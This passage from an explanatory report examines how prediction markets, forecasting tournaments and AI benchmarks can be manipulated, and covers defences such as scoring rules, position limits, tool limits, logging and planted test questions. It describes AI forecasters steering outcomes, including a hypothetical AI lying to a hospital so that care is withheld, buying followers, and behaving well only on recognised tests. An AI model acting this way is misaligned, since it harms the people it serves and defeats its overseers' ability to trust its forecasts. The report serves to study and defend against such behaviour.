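Fixed rules are more predictable, but manipulators can plan around them. For example, an exchange could postpone settling any chart contract when the winning song's plays rise by more than 50% in a day. This rule would have caught "Earrings," whose plays rose by about 70%. But it would also delay payment on some genuine hits, and the next manipulator could choose a song that needs only a 40% rise to win.

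A reasonable compromise is to make it easy to postpone a payout but hard to void the market. A large jump or a documented complaint could trigger a delay of at most a week. The exchange would then have to pay on the published figure unless the source confirmed that fakes had changed the result. A mistaken delay would cost traders a little interest, and the exchange could not void a market without outside evidence. However, this rule would miss any fraud that the source failed to find or chose not to disclose.

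### US rules on which contracts exchanges may list

In the United States, exchanges also have to consider manipulation before trading starts. The third of 23 core principles for CFTC-regulated exchanges requires them to list only contracts that are "not readily susceptible to manipulation". An exchange can certify for itself that a contract complies. Greenberg Traurig's *CFTC Regulatory Developments on Prediction Markets and Event Contracts* explains that the exchange must give the agency a detailed analysis of how the contract settles and resists manipulation.

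On 12 March 2026, CFTC staff issued an advisory reminding exchanges of these duties, as Markets Media's *CFTC Staff Issues Prediction Markets Advisory* (2026) reports. According to InGame, the advisory warns that some kinds of contract may "create a heightened potential for manipulation or price distortion." One concern is contracts that depend on the actions of one person or a small group, such as a referee's decisions. Regulatory Oversight's *CFTC Issues New Guidance for Prediction Markets* (2026) interprets the advisory as telling exchanges to avoid contracts whose outcome "a single actor can easily manipulate."

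Whether this covers follower counts depends on what "single actor" means. Nobody has official control over a follower count the way a referee does over a decision, and the count normally reflects many people's choices, but one person can change it with $150. If the test is how cheaply someone could decide the outcome, many contracts on followers and charts should fail. The CFTC had not settled the matter in March 2026, when it asked the public whether event contracts are unusually easy to manipulate.

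A later advisory told exchanges to specify their data sources and methods and not to submit "broad, template-style certifications", according to KPMG's *Prediction Markets* (2026). Broad certifications matter for metrics because one set of terms can cover many accounts or songs, some far easier to manipulate than others.

On 4 December 2026 the CFTC approved a final rule on event contracts that involve terrorism, assassination, war, gaming or illegal activity. Newsroom America's *CFTC Approves Final Rule on Event Contracts Involving Enumerated Activities* (2026) gives the rule's title as *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations*. The version proposed in June included the risk of manipulation and weaknesses in settlement among the reasons to reject such a contract.

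Contracts on online metrics will probably fall outside that test. Gayed's *The CFTC Just Wrote the Prediction-Market Rulebook* (2026) explains that a contract "involves" a listed activity only if an event in that activity determines how the contract settles. K&L Gates' *2026 Mid-Year Prediction Market Report* (2026) gives two examples from the agency's proposal. A contract on oil shipments doesn't involve war just because a war could affect them, and a contract on attendance at a football game doesn't involve gaming. By the same reasoning, a contract on a song's chart position doesn't involve illegal activity just because someone could commit fraud to change that position. The core principle on manipulation would still apply to such a contract.

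US law treats film box-office receipts much more strictly than other entertainment metrics. The CFTC approved contracts on them in 2010, but the law now excludes them from its definition of a commodity, according to the CFTC's *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026). Faking ticket sales means buying tickets, so receipts are more expensive to manipulate than a follower count.

Another new rule requires exchanges to collect data on traders' identities from 29 January 2027 (Tupikova, 2026, *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule*). The data may make manipulators easier to identify when investigators already suspect a faked result, but they won't show who bought the followers. The CFTC's listing rules also apply only to exchanges, so organisers of forecasting tournaments and AI benchmarks can use any sources.

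### Kalshi's canceled flight contracts

Roberts (2026), in *Kalshi hits pause on flight cancellation contracts*, reports that Kalshi put a planned contract on hold before anyone could trade it. The contract would have let people bet on the number of canceled flights at an airport. Kalshi had intended to launch it on 15 July 2026, but said the next day that it would not go ahead for now.

Flight cancellations are harder to fake than follower counts because an airline has to cancel a real flight, but people can still manipulate them. Critics warned that airport workers might collude or that someone might phone in a false threat to shut an airport. Kalshi's rules would have banned bets by airport officials, union officials and security staff, but someone making a false threat needs no inside position. The main deterrent would have been the severe criminal penalties for such threats.

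FlightAware, a flight-tracking company, also said that Kalshi could not use its data to settle the contracts. Kalshi replied that the information was public. Roberts does not establish whether Kalshi stopped because of this dispute or because of the public criticism, and neither shows that the regulator would have blocked the contract.

A publisher has good reason to object when its data is used to settle bets, because the bets can give strangers a motive to corrupt that data or disrupt the events it records. Exchanges could ask for permission before using a source and agree with the publisher in advance on how it will report suspicious activity. Such an agreement might have delayed the payout on "Earrings."

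## Changing the scores, the stakes and the agents' permissions

If a tournament's sponsor needs a forecast of a particular account's follower count, the organizers can't switch to a metric that is harder to manipulate. They can still change how they score forecasters, how much anyone can win, and what AI entrants can do while a question is open.

### Scores that follow the sponsor's wishes

A prediction market on a terrorist attack might encourage one, and a company's market on a product launch might encourage sabotage. In *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*, Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009) look for scoring rules that avoid creating such incentives. They call a scoring rule principal-aligned if it never gives a forecaster a reason to do something that makes the principal, the person who wants the forecast, worse off on average.

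Suppose the principal prefers Yes on a yes-or-no question. Let G(q) be an honest forecaster's expected score when the true probability of Yes is q, with higher scores better. The scoring rule is principal-aligned if G never falls as q rises, because the forecaster then can't improve its expected score by lowering q. If there are more than two outcomes, G can depend only on how much the principal expects to benefit.

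The Brier score fails this test. With its sign reversed, G(q) is −q(1 − q), which falls as q goes from 0% to 50%. Adding a one-point bonus whenever the answer is Yes changes G(q) to q², which rises over the whole range from 0% to 100%. The bonus doesn't depend on the forecast, so an honest forecast still earns the highest expected score. A forecaster who lowers the chance of Yes from 60% to 5% gains 0.1925 points without the bonus but loses about 0.36 with it.

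These bonuses add up to a large total when many agents can interfere. Suppose each agent trades once with an automated market maker that uses the quadratic scoring rule. An agent who finds the price at b needs a bonus of 2b points if the outcome is Yes. If ten agents each find the price at 60%, the principal owes 12 points in bonuses on a Yes. Without bonuses, the principal loses at most 0.25 points in a market that opens at 50%, however many agents trade.

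Shi and colleagues prove that, with n agents, a principal-aligned mechanism costs on the order of n times as much in the worst case as one that is not principal-aligned. Chen and Pennock (2010) explain in *Designing Markets for Prediction* that every agent must gain more from the outcome the principal wants than they could make in the market by bringing about a different one.

A fair comparison also needs a minimum reward for accuracy, or the principal could save money by shrinking every payment. In a 2009 erratum, Shi and colleagues call this minimum c. They require that, for every fixed report an agent could give without looking at the evidence, honesty earns at least c more in some case. For the Brier score, c is 0.25, the largest possible gap between the scores of someone who always says 50% and someone who knows the answer.

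The basic method assumes the principal can say how much each outcome is worth. Shi and colleagues also consider principals whose wishes are uncertain and agents who can take only some actions, and find a similar overpayment.

Knowing the sponsor's wishes doesn't help much for account X, because the sponsor probably has no preference between Yes and No and just wants people to leave the count alone. G would have to be flat to remove the incentive to push in either direction, and then every forecast would earn the same score. A bonus for Yes would strengthen the incentive to push toward Yes, because raising the chance of Yes from 60% to 95% would gain the forecaster 0.5425 points instead of 0.1925. The bonus wouldn't change the ranking on a leaderboard, since every entrant would get the same extra point.

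### Scoring the error without the uncertainty

If a forecaster gives probability p to an event whose chance is q, the expected Brier score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), and lower is better. Someone who buys followers before forecasting gains by shrinking the second term. A rule that counted only the first term would remove that gain, because a forecaster who said 60% about a 60% chance would score zero, and so would one who raised the chance to 95% and said 95%.

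Nobody observes q, so an organizer would have to estimate the first term. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* shows that scoring with an unbiased estimate of this kind of error rewards correct forecasts even when the forecasts influence events. One such estimate is (p − y₁)(p − y₂), which averages (p − q)² when y₁ and y₂ are independent outcomes that are each 1 with probability q and 0 otherwise.

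The question about Account X's followers at noon on 31 December resolves only once, so there is no second outcome to use. Even a perfect estimate would not protect a tournament that locks forecasts early from manipulation. A forecaster committed to 90% when the true chance is 60% could still improve the expected score by 0.09 by buying enough followers to raise the chance to 90%.

### Scoring two forecasters against each other

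In *Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson (2025) proposes making forecasters compete. In one example, a hospital asks an AI how likely a patient is to die with and without extra care. The true chances are 20% with it and 90% without it. An AI that maximizes its accuracy would prefer the hospital to withhold care, because a 90% chance is easier to predict than a 20% one. It could claim the patient is even more likely to die with extra care than without it. The hospital would then withhold the care, and nobody would find out the claim was false.

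Hudson proposes asking two or more AIs and scoring each on its own accuracy minus the average accuracy of the others, so that the scores add up to zero. An AI then gains nothing by making the patient's fate more predictable, because that raises every AI's accuracy equally. An AI that lies about the extra care also risks losing points, because another AI could tell the truth, persuade the hospital to provide the care, and win points when the false prediction fails.

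Hudson proves that this works if all the AIs know the true probabilities and the hospital believes the most favorable prediction for each option. In every equilibrium, the hospital then chooses the best option and receives an honest prediction for it. Among scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum rules of this form can achieve this result.

The experimental evidence is limited to a small simulation with eight possible actions and eight outcomes. Models that Hudson trained without zero-sum scoring learned to steer the user toward predictable actions. Their accuracy across all actions rose at first, then fell sharply, and the user's results leveled off. With zero-sum scoring, accuracy and the user's results both kept improving.

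The proof covers influence through what a forecaster reports, and buying followers works outside the report. Hudson does not analyze that case, but the Brier formula can be extended to it. Suppose two forecasters have locked in forecasts of r₁ and r₂, and each one's relative score is the other's Brier score minus their own. If the first forecaster raises the true probability by d, that forecaster's expected relative score improves by

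2d(r₁ − r₂).

If two forecasters under zero-sum scoring predict 90% and 60%, raising the event's probability by 10 percentage points increases the first forecaster's expected score by 0.06 and lowers the second's by the same amount. The second forecaster therefore has an equal incentive to lower the probability. Zero-sum scoring removes the incentive to influence the outcome only if the two forecasts are the same.

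Two honest forecasters who know the same facts will agree, but one who secretly plans a purchase to change the outcome knows something the other doesn't. If the purchase would raise account X's chance from 60% to 95%, the buyer can forecast 95% while the rival still forecasts 60%. The buyer's expected gain over the rival is then 0.1225, the same as the gain over the market price on Foresight Arena. The gain disappears if the rival finds out in time and also forecasts 95%.

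Hudson acknowledges that the proof relies on the forecasters sharing information, but suggests that this matters less when both are copies of one model. In the simulation, slight differences between one model's predictions did not lead to dishonesty. But two companies competing in a tournament would have no reason to tell each other what they had bought.

### Limiting how much a trader can hold

An exchange can make manipulating the settlement price unprofitable by limiting how many contracts each trader can hold. Zhang (2021), in *Competition and Manipulation in Derivative Contract Markets*, models traders who can trade a good while holding contracts that settle on its price. The more contracts they hold, the harder they push the price. The variance of the resulting price error grows with the square of the typical position, so halving every position cuts the variance by three-quarters. In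 some versions of the model, a position limit leaves every trader better off.

Zhang gives a natural gas price in Houston as an example of a small market that settles much larger bets. The price comes from trades of about 1.4 million units of gas a week, while the open contracts often cover more than 75 million units. Zhang argues that regulators could set limits using data they already collect. According to an article from Chicago Booth, an earlier version of the paper included an index that marked markets scoring above 0.7 as potentially vulnerable. The Houston contract raised concern, while the large markets for gold, cattle and Brent crude oil did not.

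For a follower count, the limit has to stay below the number of contracts at which steering breaks even. That number is about 300 for account X's gap of 6,000 followers and about 30 for a gap of 600. The exchange has to set the limit before anyone knows the size of the gap, so a safe limit might allow only a few dozen dollars per person.

"Earrings" could have had a higher limit. If fake plays costing $2,600 to $9,000 were certain to win a bet made at 3 cents, a trader would need about 2,700 to 9,300 contracts to break even, far fewer than the 70,000 that were probably open.

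Low limits also drive away honest traders. If Davies could buy only 2,700 contracts on each artist, his usual return of about 1% would earn him about $27 per artist. For that amount, he might not have studied Spotify's figures and noticed the fake plays.

Dutt and Harris (2005), in *Position limits for cash-settled derivative contracts*, develop a model for setting limits that apply only to the positions traders carry into final settlement. They recommend such limits for markets without enough surveillance. Traders could hold more contracts before settlement, which would keep the market active. But a trader could buy followers for account X on 28 December, wait for the price of Yes to rise, and sell before the limit applied.

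Futures markets commonly use position limits, and their regulators can often see who holds each position. On prediction markets, a manipulator could get around a limit by spreading contracts over several exchanges or recruiting friends to hold some. If three exchanges each allow 299 contracts on account X, one person can hold 897, which is enough to make steering profitable.

### Giving exposed questions less weight

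Tournaments and benchmarks can limit how much a question counts, though they can't limit contracts. Suppose an entrant manipulates ten of a benchmark's 100 questions, raising the probability of the outcome it predicted from 60% to 95% on each. Giving those questions a tenth of the normal weight would reduce the improvement in the entrant's mean Brier score from about 0.019 to about 0.002.

The benchmark would lose little precision. If the questions are independent and equally uncertain, the reduced weights increase the random error in an entrant's average by about 4%, while dropping the ten questions would increase it by about 5%. The larger drawback is that the benchmark would provide less evidence of how well entrants forecast music, social media and other popular subjects. A benchmark can draw many of its questions from sources other than follower counts, as ForecastBench does with official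 statistics.

The organizer needs to fix the weights before anyone forecasts. Good Judgment Open's scoring rewarded exaggeration because the effective weight of a forecast depended on how the question turned out.

Entrants should also have to answer every question. Sempere and Lawsen prove that a forecaster with an average Brier score of p(1 − p) should skip any question whose probability lies between p and 1 − p, even when they know it exactly. Someone averaging 0.16 should skip everything between 20% and 80%, including account X at 60%. But if they can raise that chance to 95%, their expected score on the question falls to 0.0475, and answering it would improve their average. Optional questions would let manipulators choose the metrics they can move while honest forecasters skip them.

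### Paying for accuracy instead of rank

*Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) shows that a prize for first place gives forecasters a reason to exaggerate. Suppose a forecaster believes an event has an 80% chance and knows that a rival will say 90%. The forecaster would win with a report of 80% only if the event doesn't happen, but would win with a report of 95% if it does, so exaggerating raises the chance of winning from 20% to 80%.

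The winner of Kaggle's 2017 competition to predict college basketball games told the company that he had modeled his competitors' likely entries as well as the games. He then looked for the entry most likely to win a prize.

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest with a single prize can strictly reward honesty unless chance plays some part in choosing the winner. They propose a lottery in which better scores buy a better chance of winning. With two forecasters, each one's chance could be

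½ × (1 + the rival's Brier score − their own).

The lottery also weakens the incentive to steer the outcome. Suppose two forecasters competing for $1,000 put the chance of a Yes at 90% and 60%. If the prize goes to the top-ranked forecaster, the first wins only if the answer is Yes, so raising the chance of Yes by 10 percentage points is worth $100 to them. In the lottery, the same increase raises their chance of winning by only 3 percentage points, which is worth $30.

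The incentive is very small in a large tournament. Suppose 30 entrants compete for a $50,000 prize over 297 questions, and the organizer averages each entrant's chances of winning over all the questions. An entrant who raised the probability of one outcome from 60% to 95%, while everyone else forecast 60%, would add about 69 cents to their expected prize.

But no entrant's chance of winning could then exceed 1 in 15, however well they forecast. Another version by Witkowski and colleagues, for independent events, holds a separate lottery on each question and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. With enough questions, this almost always picks the best forecaster, so it restores some of the reward for steering when two entrants are close.

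An organizer could also pay everyone according to their score. Witkowski and colleagues note that this is rare outside laboratories, partly because one large prize attracts more attention and is simpler to pay. Neither method affects an AI company that wants to top a leaderboard for publicity rather than for prize money.

### Training only on questions that have resolved

Many developers already train models only on past events. This never rewards a model for steering outcomes, but it gives the model no practice on the newest kinds of question.

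This method does not guarantee how a model will behave once it can affect events. Hudson notes that a model trained on history might keep pursuing a good score when it can influence the outcome.

Training on past data may also be a weak correction for a model that has already learned to manipulate. Hudson tested this in the same simulation by removing the reward for influencing the user's choice, which resembles training on historical data alone. The manipulation declined, but zero-sum training with two slightly different predictions reduced it faster and further.

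*Safe Predictive Agents with Joint Scoring Rules*, a discussion of this research, says a model might learn to avoid manipulation only in the artificial situations used for training, though it calls this a somewhat unnatural way to generalize. Developers would still need to test for it under realistic conditions.

### Withholding tools

An organizer can keep agents from posting, logging in or spending money, much as Prediction Arena restricted its trading agents. That study did not compare agents with and without the restrictions, so it can't show how much they helped.

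A bot that does its own research needs some web access. Its operator could provide a browser that can read pages but can't submit forms or log in. This would probably lower accuracy on questions where the evidence is behind a search form or a subscription.

Even reading can change some metrics. Opening a video may add a view, and looking up a term may add a search. A few visits would rarely matter, but thousands of bots researching the same obscure video could change its count noticeably. The organizer could instead give every bot the same saved copy of the page, although the copy might be hours out of date.

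Tool limits protect against an agent that steers on its own initiative, but not against an operator who buys the followers.

### Separating forecasters from agents that act

Some companies will want one AI agent to forecast sales and another to run advertising. If both are trying to win the same bet, the advertising agent can make the forecast come true without either agent using tools it isn't allowed to use. The company could hide forecasts and bets from the advertising agent and make sure that agent's reward doesn't depend on them.

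Zhang considers a similar rule for financial markets that would bar anyone who trades a good from holding contracts on its price. This would remove the incentive to manipulate entirely, but Zhang thinks it is usually impractical. Gas companies, for example, trade gas and also need contracts to protect themselves against price changes.

Separation has worked in at least one simple AI experiment, the one in which Krueger and colleagues moved agents between environments.

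This leaves the forecaster less informed. If it doesn't know that the company will advertise account X next week, it will underestimate the account's growth. Forecasts are also much less useful to the company if the agents that make its decisions never see them. A partial solution is to send the advertising plan to the forecaster but let it send nothing back until the question settles.

### Logging what agents do

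Organizers can require a complete record of each agent's posts, payments and tool calls, and check it before they pay. Chan models audits that penalize forecasters for misreporting. But a forecaster who buys followers to change the follower count that settles a question can still report the new probability honestly, so an audit has to examine actions as well as forecasts.

Suppose a trader with 1,000 Yes contracts makes a $105 to $150 purchase that raises the chance of Yes from 60% to 95%. If the exchange confiscates the whole payout whenever it detects such a purchase, it has to detect about 21% to 26% of them to make the scheme unprofitable. If it instead refunds the trader's original stake, it has to detect more than half.

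Zhang explains that financial regulators usually prosecute price manipulation using emails and chat messages that reveal a trader's intent, and that careful traders can avoid leaving such evidence. An automatic log of an AI agent's payments would be harder to avoid, because it would record the purchase whether or not the agent explained it.

A log covers only what happens inside the system that keeps it, so it would miss followers that the operator bought by phone. Developers may also refuse to share logs that reveal how their bots work, although a tournament could request logs only from prizewinners.

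### Planting test questions

Organizers could run the missing direct test of whether agents steer metrics by writing questions about metrics the organizers control. They could set up small websites with visitor counters or polls and ask agents to predict the final numbers. For each question, they would randomly give agents contracts that pay on either Yes or No. If the counts tend to end higher when agents hold Yes, the agents are probably moving them.

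The organizer has the raw records, so the test can catch pushes too small to notice on a public site. Catching an agent that rarely steers may still take many questions. If it steers on 5% of questions, the organizer needs 59 questions for a 95% chance of seeing at least one attempt.

Test questions take time and computing power that entrants could spend on real forecasts. Organizers should leave the test questions out of the final scores. If the test includes a shop that sells followers, organizers should simulate the shop so that no money reaches real sellers.

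An agent that recognizes an unfamiliar website as a test may behave well there but not elsewhere. Organizers could make the planted questions look more ordinary by asking about real accounts and songs, but other people also follow those accounts and play those songs, so the organizers couldn't know exactly how much the counts would have grown without the agent.
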